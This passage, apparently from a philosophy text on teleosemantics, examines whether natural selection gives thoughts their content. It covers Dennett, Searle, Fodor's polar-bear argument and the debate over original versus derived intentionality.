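Dennett uses his story of the two black boxes to ask what the supposed missing ingredient would explain. The lights on one box depend on whether the other box has sent a true sentence or a false one. If the scientists change a single bit in a message, an amber light almost always comes on, because the change ruins the English sentence that the message encodes. Until the scientists learn about the sentences, they can predict which light a new message will produce only by working through the whole program by hand, but afterwards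 even a child could make the prediction.

Some philosophers in the story reject this. They say that the messages have only imitation meanings and that the lights really respond to some very complicated pattern of symbols, although they cannot describe it. The builders ask what these philosophers would have said if they had opened the boxes and found the two builders inside, doing the same thing by hand. Presumably they would have agreed that truth and falsehood explained the lights. Dennett wants the reader to conclude that meaning explains just as much when it is derived, which leaves nothing more for original intentionality to explain.

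The story is effective against anyone who thinks that derived meaning is fake, but Searle accepts that it is real. In his terms, the messages have derived intentionality because they are sentences in a language that people speak, and because the builders designed the boxes to exchange them. He can agree that the messages' meaning explains the behavior of the lights and still ask where the builders got their own intentionality.

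Dennett draws the same moral for evolution. He says that someone could know every physical detail about every giraffe that ever lived and still not understand why giraffes have long necks without asking for the reasons that Mother Nature endorsed. But the two cases differ. Nobody in the story can state the pattern in the lights without mentioning truth and falsehood, while a biologist can simply say that giraffes with longer necks had more offspring because they could reach more food. This explanation leaves out the physical detail, as Dennett wants, and gives the reason for the long necks, but Searle could accept all of it because it uses no notion of meaning.

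### Functions that need no observer

The giraffe explanation also offers a way to resist the first step of Searle's argument, because it would be true even if nobody had ever valued a giraffe's survival. Hearts likewise existed for hundreds of millions of years before any creature could think about them, and they spread because they pumped blood. On the selected-effects view, that history makes pumping their function. People's values may explain why biologists study hearts, but they are not part of the definition of function.

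Searle comes close to conceding this. He notes that Millikan presents "proper function" as a new technical term, defined by copying and causation, and says that nobody could object to it as such. He objects to treating it as an account of the ordinary notion of function. He argues that his heart would still have the function of pumping blood if Darwin's theory turned out to be false. William Harvey described the circulation of the blood in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published that theory. Searle also points out that colds spread germs and would not exist if they didn't, so the definition apparently makes spreading germs their function, which nobody would ordinarily say.

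Neither objection matters much to a theory of content, because Millikan can base content on her technical notion whether or not it matches the everyday use of "function". The example of colds is also weaker than it looks. A biologist who studies viruses may well say that making people sneeze is one of the ways a virus has evolved to spread. It sounds wrong to call this the function of a cold because people think of a cold as something that happens to them, and they judge it by how it affects them rather than by how it helps the virus spread.

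Searle also appeals to a failure of substitution. Oars are for rowing, and rowing is simply pushing against water from a fixed pivot, yet it sounds wrong to say that oars are for pushing against water from a fixed pivot. Searle takes this as a clue, perhaps a decisive one, that functions depend on observers. This failure of substitution is no better as evidence for that claim than it was for Dennett's comparison of natural selection with a mind, since substitution also fails in ordinary causal explanations.

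Searle's most serious objection is about standards. People talk of diseased hearts and better hearts, but not of diseased stones. Searle argues that if functions are only causes, then like any other causes they set no standard, and if they do set one, it comes from values that people hold.

Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that cannot pump fails to do what its predecessors did. That comparison is a matter of historical fact and involves no approval. If a mutation leaves a virus with a protein that can no longer attach to human cells, the protein fails at what it was selected for, even though the failure is good for the patient. A stone cannot fail in this way, because no earlier stones left copies of themselves by doing something that this one can't do.

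So the charge of circularity depends on Searle's view of functions. A theory that uses the historical notion presupposes no observers and therefore no minds. But Searle can still ask why failing to do what one's ancestors did should count as being *mistaken*. The virus's protein has failed in this way, yet nobody thinks it has said or believed something false. Millikan answers that a signal differs from a protein because another mechanism uses the signal and can succeed only if the world is a certain way. Searle would reply that this too could happen in a system that believes nothing. This reply relies on the intuition behind the Chinese room, which a philosopher can share or reject without having any view about the functions of hearts.

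### Why Dennett is more exposed than Millikan

Millikan can answer the charge of circularity because she thinks facts about function hold whether or not anyone interprets them. Dennett has more difficulty answering it. In the review, he says he had often met with disapproval for suggesting that functionality is in some respects "in the eye of the beholder". He mentions this to show how much further Searle goes, but it also concedes part of Searle's first step. If natural selection has purposes only when somebody adopts the intentional stance towards it, that person must already have thoughts, and those thoughts cannot owe their content to natural selection.

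Dennett could reply that the intentional stance reveals patterns that exist whether or not anyone adopts it. In his black box example, the lights followed the truth of the messages through billions of trials before any of the scientists knew why. On this reading, biologists need the stance to find out what an organ is for, but the organ had that purpose before there were biologists. This removes the circularity, because the purpose no longer depends on interpreters.

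The reply is also compatible with indeterminacy, since Dennett does not have to let an observer choose between readings that the history of selection leaves open. But he would have to give up the remark about the beholder and accept, as Millikan does, that the history of selection determines functions wherever anything does.

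## Fodor's reply that selection cannot tell apart traits that occur together

Fodor, like Searle, denies that natural selection gave thoughts their content. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that catching flies is an adaptation in frogs, but argues that nothing follows about whether a frog that snaps is after a fly. His argument does not depend on consciousness or on what people value.

Suppose every fly in a pond is a small black dot, and the pond has no other small black dots. A naturalist could hope to see a fly there without hoping to see a black dot, because people can distinguish in thought between properties that always occur together. Fodor thinks selection cannot make this distinction and so cannot favor frogs that snap at flies over frogs that snap at black dots, since both kinds will eat the same number of flies in this pond and leave the same number of offspring.

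Fodor broadened this objection over the years. In *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin*, his response to *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Fodor (1996) argued that the intentionality of minds is quite different from the "intensionality" of selection and not reducible to it. Logicians call statements "intensional", with an s, when they fail the substitution test, as reports of thoughts do. Dennett had said that explanations by selection also fail this test, and in 1996 Fodor still wrote as if he agreed. By 2007 he doubted that selection for one trait and not another existed at all, which put him in conflict with many biologists as well as with Dennett.

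### Granny's zinnias and the polar bear

Darwin modelled natural selection on the work of animal and plant breeders. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor describes a grandmother who grows zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also happen to have the most elaborate roots. The plants she keeps have both features, but she is selecting for price, because that is what she has in mind. If buyers had preferred zinnias with short roots, she would have kept those instead.

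Fodor says that the grandmother does not have to be conscious, and that a robot without conscious thoughts would do just as well, as long as it chose with some end in view. Searle would not accept this, since he thinks a robot without consciousness has no real ends. Fodor objects to natural selection only because it has no end in view at all. He adds that nobody explains falling objects by a "Granny Gravity" who likes them to accelerate at a certain rate, and he sees no reason to treat Mother Nature differently.

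Fodor made the argument famous with the example of polar bears in "Why Pigs Don't Have Wings", an October 2007 essay that *Fodor's Folly* (2007) reprints below a hostile commentary. Polar bears are white, and they match their surroundings. In the Arctic these two traits occur together, and Fodor asks which was selected for. He says he has no idea, and that no version of adaptationism he has heard of can answer the question either. By adaptationism he means the view that organisms have their heritable traits mainly because selection fitted them to their surroundings.

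Fodor contrasts the bear with the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, an example he takes from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Its dome rests on arches, which unavoidably leave roughly triangular spaces called spandrels where they meet. The architect wanted the arches to hold up the dome, and the spandrels came with them. If cathedrals grew in the wild, with no architect, he sees nothing that would determine whether the arches were there for the sake of the spandrels or the other way round.

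The commentary accuses Fodor of misunderstanding Darwin, but it agrees with him in objecting to the phrase "selected for", which it says implies premeditation. Its defence of evolutionary biology therefore offers little support to Dennett, whose claim requires a real difference between what a trait was selected for and what merely accompanied it.

The essay also contains an empirical argument, which gives it its title. Pigs lack wings because there is nowhere on a pig to put them, not because winged pigs once existed and died out. Fodor uses such cases to argue that the internal makeup of organisms shapes evolution more than Darwinians allow. He could be right about this even if the polar bear poses no problem, since biologists can disagree about how much selection explains while agreeing on what it means for selection to explain something.

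### Why Fodor thinks no law can help

*Against Darwinism* sets out the reasoning more formally. It can be stated as follows:

1. To explain a trait by selection, one must be able to say that there was selection for that trait and not for another that always accompanied it.
2. The difference depends on what would have happened if the two traits had come apart.
3. Only two things could settle what would have happened: the intentions of an agent that does the selecting, or laws about which traits succeed.
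4. Natural selection has no intentions.
5. There are probably no laws about which traits succeed.
6. So the theory of natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do.

To support the fifth step, Fodor points out that the value of a trait depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Being green may hide an animal in a green place, but it may also hide the animal from possible mates. There is no law that large animals beat small ones or that small ones beat large ones, and the world contains plenty of both. He concludes that explanations by selection are historical narratives. Napoleon may have lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for a cavalry charge, but there is no law relating mud to the outcomes of battles.

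The third step is the weak one, as a case in one of Fodor's footnotes shows. In this version of Sober's sorting toy, only round objects fit through the holes, and all the round ones happen to be red. Fodor agrees that the toy sorts by shape, and he says that the structure of the mechanism makes this so. But that explanation relies on neither an agent's intentions nor a law about selection, so he has admitted a third possibility.

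He replies that competition is central to Darwinian selection, whereas Sober's device would treat a single marble the same as a thousand. This difference does not seem to matter, because competition affects how many extra offspring an advantage brings, but not which property brings the advantage. A polar bear's success depends on how its fur reflects light and on what seals can see against the snow. Given the ordinary laws of optics and physiology, these facts determine how a bear of another colour would fare.

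Fodor's example of a light switch supports the same conclusion. He says that when a woman turns on the lights, what would have happened otherwise depends on generalisations about electrical circuits, not on any law about women and switches. A biologist can likewise say that the case of the bears requires no law about whiteness in general, as long as there are laws about light and eyes.

### Changing the colour of the snow

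Several critics made this kind of causal reply. In the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007), the philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that animals with eyes weigh slightly more because of the proteins in their eyeballs. The extra weight always comes with the eyes, but the animal benefits from their sensitivity to light. If the weight were what mattered, he said, flatfish might as well have eyes on their undersides. For the polar bear, he suggested a comparison with mountain hares and ptarmigan, which change colour with the seasons. All these animals benefit from camouflage, and being white helps them only when it provides it.

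Fodor answered in the London Review of Books later that month that he had asked how selection itself could distinguish the traits, not how anybody could *know* which one mattered. He wrote that "selection didn't consider mountain hares when it coloured polar bears". In his view, scientists can run experiments that compare one case with another because they have minds, but selection cannot.

This is true, but the causal reply doesn't require selection to compare anything. A lorry may bring down a bridge because of its weight and not its colour, even if every lorry of that weight is red, and the collapse involves no comparison with lighter red lorries. Similarly, if the snow turned orange, white polar bears would presumably catch fewer seals and orange bears would catch more, so whiteness helps only by matching the bears to their surroundings.

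The philosopher Tim Lewens proposed a different test in the same correspondence. If bears dyed green did just as well, that would be evidence that selection had favoured warm fur and that whiteness had merely come with it. If they did worse, the test would not show whether whiteness or matching the snow was responsible, since a green bear in the snow has lost both. Lewens did not think this mattered, because polar bears are camouflaged by being white. Changing the snow instead of the fur would separate whiteness from matching.

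Lewens also noticed that Fodor had drawn the disputed distinction himself. In a forty-year experiment, breeders selected silver foxes for tameness, and the foxes also developed curly tails and floppy ears. Fodor wrote that curly tails do not improve fitness and are merely linked to tameness. Lewens replied that if we can tell the foxes' traits apart by asking which improves fitness, we can do the same in the wild, where nobody is choosing.

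Unspeak's *Natural selection*, a blog post by a puzzled admirer of Fodor, argues that there are not two traits to separate, because for a polar bear, being white simply is matching its environment. This is close to right, since a polar bear in the snow can match its surroundings only by being white. But the two properties are still different, because a brown hare on brown ground matches its surroundings without being white.

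In January 2008, five of the critics (Blackburn, Lewens, Jerry Coyne, Philip Kitcher and Steven Rose) wrote a joint letter to the London Review of Books (*Letters*, 2008). They said that natural selection requires only a trait that varies, an effect of the variation on reproduction, and some means of inheritance. They thought that whether one can single out whiteness or blending in as *the* trait selected for was a philosophical question that did not affect Darwinian explanation. This account may be enough for biologists, but it is not enough for Dennett, who wanted the history of selection to help determine what thoughts are about.

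In his reply, Fodor conceded that the two hypotheses about the bears make different predictions about an orange environment, and that an experiment could tell them apart. But he insisted that the *theory* of natural selection cannot. This expects too much of the theory by itself. Newton's theory of gravity alone does not determine whether the Moon or the Sun has more effect on the tides, since the answer also depends on their masses and distances, and nobody considers this a flaw in the theory.

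Fodor still held this view in 2010, when he and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini published *What Darwin Got Wrong*. The book combines the argument with a long discussion of internal constraints on evolution. Prospect's review of the book repeats the causal answer that helpful traits tend to spread, even if useless ones such as the heart's thumping sometimes spread with them.

### Properties that no experiment can separate

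The causal reply is limited because some properties cannot occur separately, even in principle. Water is H2O, so no environment could contain one without the other. If an animal's ancestors did well because they found water, they also did well because they found H2O. Yet a person who knows no chemistry can believe that there is water in a glass without believing that there is H2O in it. Fodor gives the similar example of someone who believes that Venus is the Morning Star but not that it is the Evening Star.

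Fodor's 1996 claim looks correct here. Thoughts can differ more finely than the effects for which traits are selected. But this does not give Fodor an advantage over Dennett, because Fodor ties thoughts to the world by causal laws, and any law that connects a thought with water also connects it with H2O. He distinguishes the belief about water from the belief about H2O by saying that they contain different mental symbols for the same stuff. A philosopher who bases content on selection can use the same explanation.

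Fodor also argues that we cannot infer what a mental state was about from its effects on survival. When Jack went up the hill to fetch water, he fell down and broke his crown. The fall reduced his chances of having children, but he had not intended to fall. Selection acts on what happens to Jack, and people with quite different intentions might have suffered the same fall.

He also thinks that evolutionary theories of content are circular. If a state has its content *because* of what it was selected for, then saying that it was selected for its content explains nothing. This would be a serious problem for anyone who made both claims, but Millikan needs only the first. She can say that a state spread because of the behaviour it produced, and that it has its content because of that history.

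Fodor also argues that using "selected for" to explain intentionality is circular, because the phrase is itself intentional. Here he seems to confuse "intentional" with "intensional", two terms he carefully distinguished on his first page. "Selected for" is intensional, but so are ordinary causal explanations that involve no thoughts, such as the one about the lorry and the bridge.

### Small steps and the scope of Darwin's theory

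Dennett's first published answer to this kind of objection was brief and scornful. In *Granny versus Mother Nature*, Dennett (1996) took Fodor to be arguing that a theory of intentionality cannot rest on evolution because natural selection contains no representations. Dennett replied that this misses the chief beauty of Darwin's idea, which explains how living things arose gradually from non-living ones and can also explain how meaning arose gradually from things that had none. He thought Fodor's doubts came from something other than familiarity with biology.

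The reply works against anyone who assumes that meaning can come only from earlier meaning. The first state with content need not have got it from another such state, just as the first living thing did not need living parents. But evolution in small steps does not explain why the resulting state has one content and not another. A series of animals that get better at catching flies also get better at catching small black dots. Dennett can accept this more easily than most, since he thinks there is sometimes no fact about which of two readings is right.

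Philip Hanson (2001), in *Darwin's Algorithm, Natural Selective History, and Intentionality Naturalized*, traces much of the disagreement between Dennett and Fodor to different ideas of what the theory of natural selection includes. He adds that they also begin with different views of what a theory of intentionality has to explain, and that contrasting ideas of explanation underlie both differences. He thinks each misjudges the relevance of selection even by the standards of his own project.

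This diagnosis fits the later dispute over the polar bear. Fodor wants general laws that imply which traits will succeed. His critics count the particular facts about snow, seals and bears as part of a Darwinian explanation. Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, accepts that natural selection is not a law like Newton's and says that nobody, including Darwin, thought it was. He regards it as a true account of how traits spread, which biologists can use to decide what to investigate. They have to do experiments to find out whether a fox does well because of its speed or because of the smooth tail that goes with it.

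Harnad also reverses the analogy with breeding. Fodor treats breeding as the clear case of selection and natural selection as a doubtful imitation. Harnad considers breeding a special case of natural selection, in which human choices are part of the environment, as predators are elsewhere. On this view, the grandmother's preference for profitable zinnias is one more cause of the flowers' success or failure. Still, she can prefer them under one description and not another, which a predator perhaps cannot do.

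Harnad suspects that Fodor's real motive comes from the study of language. Noam Chomsky had argued that children hear too little speech to learn the basic principles of grammar from it, so those principles must be innate. Harnad thinks Fodor extended this argument to concepts in general and came to distrust any theory that explains an organism's inner structure by its surroundings. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, had already looked for what Fodor's campaigns against Wittgenstein, behaviourism and artificial intelligence had in common. Fodor's motive does not affect whether his argument about co-occurring traits is sound.

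### Fodor's own theory of content

If selection does not determine what thoughts are about, something else must. In the late 1980s, Fodor proposed an account known as asymmetric dependence, which is meant to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to purposes.

Suppose somebody sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". Fodor has to explain why her thought does not mean "horse or cow". His answer is that cows cause the thought only because horses do. If horses did not make her think "horse", a cow that looked like one would not do so either. But horses would still make her think "horse" even if she could always recognise a cow. The connection between cows and the thought therefore depends on the one between horses and the thought, but not the reverse. For this reason, Fodor holds that the thought is about horses and that applying it to a cow is an error.

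Fodor thus relies on claims about what would happen in other circumstances, just as Sober does. He thinks he can do so because there are laws connecting horses with thoughts of horses, even if these laws hold only when other things are equal. Rosenberg, who denied that the self-correcting enzyme has real desires, accuses him of a double standard. Fodor cites Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, as an example of such a law. Rosenberg points out that it has many exceptions and that nobody has listed the conditions under which it holds. He argues that if economics and psychology can explain things with such generalisations, so can biology.

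Dennett had objected that no solution of this kind works without an assumption about what the mechanism is for, and his vending machine example illustrates the problem for asymmetric dependence. Slugs seem to put the machine into state Q only because quarters do, since nobody would have built a machine to accept slugs, and a better machine would accept quarters and reject slugs. By Fodor's test, Q therefore means "quarter", but only if one takes the owners' wishes into account. If one considers only the existing mechanism, any change that stopped it from responding to the slugs it accepts would also stop it from responding to quarters, so neither connection depends on the other.

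The frog's response to flies and pellets is similar. Fodor could accept that the frog's signal is about small dark things in general, much as Neander does. With people, he has a further reply. Jones cannot tell a schmorse from a horse, but if he learned to, he might stop calling schmorses "horses" and go on using the word for horses. That would give Fodor the asymmetry he needs. However, the obvious explanation is that Jones already meant horses, and the theory was supposed to explain what makes this true.

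Fodor can reply that it does not matter why one connection depends on the other, as long as it does. This avoids the circle but does not explain how brains came to have states that meet the condition. Selection and learning might explain that, even if asymmetric dependence is the right account of what content is.

### Rosenberg and three conclusions from one premise

Rosenberg defends Darwin against Fodor but accepts much of what Fodor says about selection and the mind. He thinks Fodor has discovered a real consequence of Darwinism and mistaken it for a refutation. He compares Fodor with Einstein, who argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics must be incomplete because it implied "spooky" action at a distance. The implication turned out to be correct, and physicists kept the theory.

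Rosenberg starts from the premise that physics allows no real purposes in nature. He argues that only blind variation and environmental filtering can produce even the appearance of purpose, so if brain states have content, these processes must have given it to them. But he holds that these processes cannot make a state mean "fly" rather than "fly or pellet". He concludes that brain states, in people as well as frogs, do not have determinate contents.

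Fodor, Dennett and Rosenberg can all start from the premise that a history of selection does not give each thought exactly one content. They draw different conclusions because they combine it with different beliefs:

| | What he holds fixed | What he concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | Thoughts have determinate content | Their content does not come from selection |
| Dennett | Their content comes from selection | It is real but sometimes indeterminate |
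| Rosenberg | Only selection could supply content, and it would have to be determinate | Brain states have no such content |

Millikan and Neander avoid the choice by rejecting the premise, at least for most thoughts. Rosenberg's own defence of Darwin gives them some support. He claims there is no selection *for* traits in nature, only selection *against* them. Two genes that lie close together on a chromosome may spread as a pair, even if one is harmful, until a chance break separates them and the environment can remove the harmful one.

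But the polar bear raises the same question about selection against traits, since brown bears may have died out because they were brown or because they stood out against the snow. Rosenberg answers such questions as Sober does. The molecule that carries oxygen in blood is also red, and he says animals would have suffered if it had carried oxygen badly, but not if it had been another colour. By the same reasoning, frogs would have suffered if their snapping had brought them no food, but not if it had brought them no pellets. This rules out "fly or pellet" as a description of what helped them, but leaves open whether the signal is about flies, food or small dark things.

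Rosenberg's conclusion is also hard to state without relying on the determinate content he denies. When he claims that brains lack determinate content, he means something definite that people can understand and accept or reject. He accepts that language, too, is less determinate than it seems, but he then has to explain how his own sentences express his view rather than a rival one.

Rosenberg and Dennett later debated purposes in an exchange of letters. Rosenberg asked how natural selection could turn reasons into causes. He could see how people turn sounds and marks into symbols, but not how nature could have done so before there were people. Dennett answered with his idea of free-floating rationales. Bears, for example, have a good reason to hibernate, but neither they nor natural selection represents it. People do represent reasons, and a person who hears a reason may act on it, so it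 is the representation that has effects. This leaves Rosenberg's question about symbols partly unanswered, because it does not explain what makes the first representation a representation of that reason.

Dennett answered that question with an argument about codes. Even a small crossword with two complete solutions is hard to compose, and he thought it would be vastly harder to find two conflicting but equally good translations of everything people have ever said. McCarthy had used the same kind of argument against Dennett in 1986. The argument gives Dennett a good reason to say, against Rosenberg, that human language has a largely settled meaning. It gives little support to the same claim about the frog, whose few signals constrain an interpreter far less.

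## Whether being produced by selection makes content borrowed

Searle and Fodor both deny that natural selection gave human thoughts their content. Even if they are wrong, and no human brain state would be about anything without a long history of selection, Dennett needs another step to conclude that our intentionality is derived "in just the same way" as that of robots, books and maps. A map shows a coastline because a mapmaker who could already think about coastlines drew it to show one. Dennett therefore has to show that our thoughts borrowed their content from natural selection, not only that selection produced the brains that have those thoughts.

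### Two senses of "derived"

The philosopher Fred Adams distinguished causally derived from semantically derived content in a comment on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about whether a person's mind can include tools such as notebooks. He calls content causally derived if a causal process produced it, as some process must have produced the first mind with content. He calls content semantically derived if one mind imposes a meaning on a symbol in another mind, so that the symbol means what the first mind intended, whatever the second might use it to represent. Adams thinks that Dennett and many others blur the two.

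A shopping list is derived in both senses, since a shopper wrote it and it means milk because the shopper had milk in mind. If people evolved, their thoughts are derived in the causal sense, but this is a very weak claim. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, points out that his shirt is white partly because he did not drip coffee on it that morning. Nobody would call its colour "derived" for that reason.

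John Haugeland, whom Dennett counted as an ally, gave a more exact account of the semantic sense. He compared derived intentionality to the image in a photocopy. One photocopy may be made from another, but the series has to start with an original. He also held that a thing's intentionality is derived only if it comes from something else *with the same content*. The word "milk" on the list meets this condition because the shopper's thought was also about milk.

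Jones's thought that there is a horse outside would count as derived under Haugeland's definition only if natural selection had content about horses to pass on. But Dennett ended the chain with selection because it represents nothing, so it has no content to pass on. The first evolved thoughts were therefore original by Haugeland's definition, just as a printed page is the original of its photocopies even though a printing press produced it.

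Dennett could reply that selection has something close enough to content. He said that selection "recognised" errors as errors when it favoured the enzyme that removes them. If selection favoured frogs for catching flies, there was a reason involving flies before any frog had a signal about them, and perhaps the signal inherited its content from that reason. This is the best case for Dennett, but it applies to a limited range of content. No such reason ever involved Flaubert and Balzac, so Searle's belief that one was the better novelist cannot have inherited its content this way.

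Adams's two senses leave out a further kind of dependence. Millikan thinks that the history of selection not only produces a mental state but also makes it mean what it does. If content counts as derived whenever facts outside the thinker settle what it is, Dennett's conclusion follows from Millikan's theory. But it also follows from Fodor's theory, in which laws connecting horses with thoughts of horses settle what those thoughts are about, and from Dretske's, which appeals to information. Dennett would then be asserting something that two of his main opponents never denied.

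### Historical dependence and what settles a meaning

Adams and his colleague Kenneth Aizawa defend the distinction because they need it in another debate. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook the way other people recall them from memory. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Adams and Aizawa disagree, partly because they believe thinking requires underived content, and the writing in a notebook has meaning only by convention.

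Clark objected that thoughts can depend on conventions too. Someone may solve a problem by picturing two overlapping circles, where the overlap stands for whatever belongs to both of two groups. The circles have this meaning only because mathematicians adopted it. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply that the convention explains what circles on paper mean, and that the meaning of a mental picture of circles is a separate matter. Similarly, they argue, nobody would have mental images of cars if nobody had invented cars, but that historical fact does not explain what makes an image an image of a car.

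The same reply applies to Dennett's memorised shopping list. The shopper's memory of the word "milk" need not have its content by convention, even if she remembers the word only because she wrote it down, and the written word means milk only because English speakers use it that way. Adams and Aizawa add that people can agree to let a yellow flag mean surrender because they can all pick out yellow flags, but they cannot agree on what a particular group of neurons will mean because nobody knows which neurons to pick.

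This is a good argument against the idea that brain states get their content by agreement. It is less effective against the idea that they get it from natural selection, which can act on neurons without anyone identifying them. The car example is not decisive either. The invention of cars is easy to distinguish from whatever makes an image represent a car, but Millikan claims that, for mental states, their history is what settles their meaning. The example does show that this claim needs its own defence. Dennett cannot establish it just by observing that there would have been no thoughts without evolution.

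A different objection, from Justin Fisher, is that many ordinary mental states seem to get their content from other mental states, as memories and the materials of imagination do from perceptions. Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, answers that "derived" has several meanings. He describes a Turing machine, a simple computer, that adds one to any number. Its makers have decided to represent each number by a row of that many strokes. Given a row of four, the machine adds another stroke and stops. In one sense it has derived a representation of five, but the row means five because of the makers' decision, not the calculation. Aizawa thinks that memory and imagination likewise reuse contents the brain already has, without one part of the brain setting up conventions for another. He admits that perceptions of relations, such as one thing being on top of another, are harder to explain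 this way.

Aizawa treats "derived" as another word for "conventional". This makes it easy to deny that the content of human thoughts is derived, since natural selection sets up no conventions. But the definition is too narrow to cover the machines that started the dispute. The engineers who build the sleeper's robot only have to build its detectors to find energy sources, and do not have to agree with anyone about what the detectors will mean. If this is enough for derived content, convention is not essential to it, and Dennett can still ask whether selection does for us what the engineers did for the robot.

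Adams and Aizawa can accept this because their view, as Aizawa repeats, does not rule out non-derived content in machines or other objects outside the head. Adams says that a thinking machine would need symbols that are meaningful to the machine itself because of its own interactions with its surroundings. So they can agree with Dennett that people and a sufficiently sophisticated robot are alike, and still reject his assumption that all of an artefact's meaning is derived.

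### Four claims and a lone thinker

No consistent position includes all four of the claims that Adams and Aizawa attribute to Dennett in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, but he could hold some of them together:

| Claims held together | What they require | What they cost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lack original intentionality and have only the derived kind | Something else has the original kind, and Dennett's candidate is natural selection | Selection must have content to pass on |
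| Humans have only derived intentionality, and nothing has the original kind | Derivation can begin with something that has no content | "Derived" no longer means taken over from something with content |
| The two kinds do not differ, and nothing has a special original kind | All content depends on interpretation in the same way | Dennett can no longer say that human content is *only* derived |

Dennett's 1987 chapter mostly supports the first combination, since he says there that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. His remark that selection represents nothing fits the second combination better. *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* attributes something like the third to him. On this reading, Dennett does not really believe in derived intentionality either, because adopting the intentional stance towards a thing adds nothing to it and only gives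 people a useful way to describe patterns in its behaviour.

Adams and Aizawa think Dennett never properly addressed what they call the problem of the lone thinker. Suppose the universe contains only one being that can think. It cannot have borrowed the content of its thoughts from another mind. So if everyone's content comes from somebody else's, this being has no thoughts, which is hard to believe if it is otherwise just like us. Adams applies the same reasoning to the history of life. He does not believe in God, so he concludes that the first mind on Earth had only non-derived content.

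Dennett's obvious answer is that the lone thinker evolved, and that its thoughts got their content from natural selection. This repeats the earlier difficulty, because natural selection caused the thinker to have content but had no content itself. He could say instead that an observer, if there were one, would succeed in predicting the thinker's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. This seems a better answer, but it makes the thinker's beliefs depend on how the thinker behaves, and does not require them to be derived from anything.

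The problem arises whether thoughts or language came first, because whatever first had content had nothing to borrow it from. In a note, *Defending Non-Derived Content* considers the view that meaningful signals came first. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for predators above and below them, and these calls might have meant something before any monkey intended them to. If so, the calls would have had the original content, and thoughts might have borrowed theirs from the calls.

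Another note in the same paper concerns Dennett's comparison between genes and the sleeper. People may be born with some representations, but these are not representations *for* the genes, because genes do not use them as a shopper uses her list. This difference separates thoughts from shopping lists but not people from the robot, because the sleeper is unconscious for four centuries and never consults the robot's inner states. If those states have derived content, it must be because of what she and her engineers wanted when they built the robot, whereas genes never wanted anything.

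David Beisecker has defended original intentionality from a position much closer to Dennett's. In *Dennett's Overlooked Originality* (2006), he admires Dennett's positive account of the mind but thinks Dennett's campaign against mystery-mongers made him too dismissive of original intentionality. Beisecker had argued since 2002 that it is much less of a myth than Dennett supposed, once philosophers are clear about what they mean by it. He proposes using the notion to distinguish grades of mentality, such as how people represent the world from how thermostats and frogs do.

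On this approach, whether a creature's intentionality is original depends on what kind of mind it has, not on how it came to have that mind, so an evolved creature can have original intentionality. Dennett had already made room for such a distinction when he asked how far the cuckoo chick's reason for pushing out eggs is the chick's own. He resisted drawing a sharp line between the chick and a human murderer, but Beisecker's grades do not require one. The proposal is not everything Searle and Fodor wanted, since a machine might reach the highest grade. But it also removes Dennett's reason for calling human intentionality derived, because a creature's grade does not depend on whether selection, engineers or anything else produced it.

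### Whether selection explains why an individual has its traits

Nanay criticizes an earlier step in the argument. He says that intentionality can be derived only if something outside the system at least partly explains it. For humans, that would be natural selection. But philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection explains why any individual has the traits it has.

Nanay asks what follows when we already know that a trait has a history of selection. If selection favoured sharp teeth over blunt ones in the ancestors of cats, does that help to explain why a particular cat has sharp teeth? This question differs from the familiar complaint that Dennett sees adaptations everywhere, which is about whether most traits have such a history.

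Elliott Sober argues that being produced by selection does not make content borrowed. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives the daughter a useful trait that her brother lacks. He dies young, but she survives and has a daughter of her own, who inherits the trait. Sober says the granddaughter has the trait because the mutation arose in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle's death makes no difference, since she would have had the same mother and the same genes if he had lived. According to Sober, selection removes some animals but does not give the others their traits.

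Karen Neander replied that selection does help explain an individual's traits when it is cumulative, meaning changes build up over generations. She accepts Sober's conclusion for selection that is not cumulative. For example, the fastest-growing clay crystal in a pool may crowd out all the others, but its structure does not change.

The difference matters because selection affects which new variants are likely to appear. Suppose a better eye requires two mutations, each of which occurs in about one birth in a million. If only a handful of animals carry the first mutation, the second will probably never occur in any of them. If selection spreads the first mutation until a million carriers are born each generation, the second will occur in about one of them per generation. Without selection, probably no animal would have the better eye. Sober can still say that each animal with the better eye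 got it from its own parents, through mutations in its ancestors.

The dispute arises partly because people use "selection" for different things. David Hull defined it as repeated cycles of copying and interaction with the environment, and mutation is part of the copying. On that definition, Sober could not easily say that mutation helps to explain a trait but selection does not. But Nanay does not think the dispute is only about a word, because Sober and Neander both ask whether the environment's effects on earlier generations help to explain the traits of later ones.

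Nanay objects that Dennett's argument takes a controversial claim for granted, although he lists himself among Sober's critics. He thinks that cumulative selection can explain an individual's traits when resources are limited. The uncle's death might then matter after all, because it could leave food that the mother needed in order to breed.

Dennett has a good reply to part of this. He can say that selection explains why human beings in general have brains that can think about horses, without having to explain why Jones in particular does. Nanay agrees that the general explanation would be enough. But he thinks Sober's other point is still a problem, because if selection only eliminates, it may be unable to explain what human minds in general are supposed to do.

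This seems to require too much of selection. Something can get a purpose from a process that did nothing to create its abilities. The holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama adds nothing to the coin detector he chooses, but his choice gives it a new purpose. Selection might likewise determine what hearts are for by preserving the ones that pumped well, even if mutations produced them all. Luque's island birds also show that selection can spread a variant without eliminating any others. So Sober's argument about the two offspring does little to weaken Dennett's claim. Dennett needs to explain why hearts and eyes have their purposes, which doesn't require explaining how a particular animal came to have those organs.

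### Corkscrews, hearts and an eagle's wing

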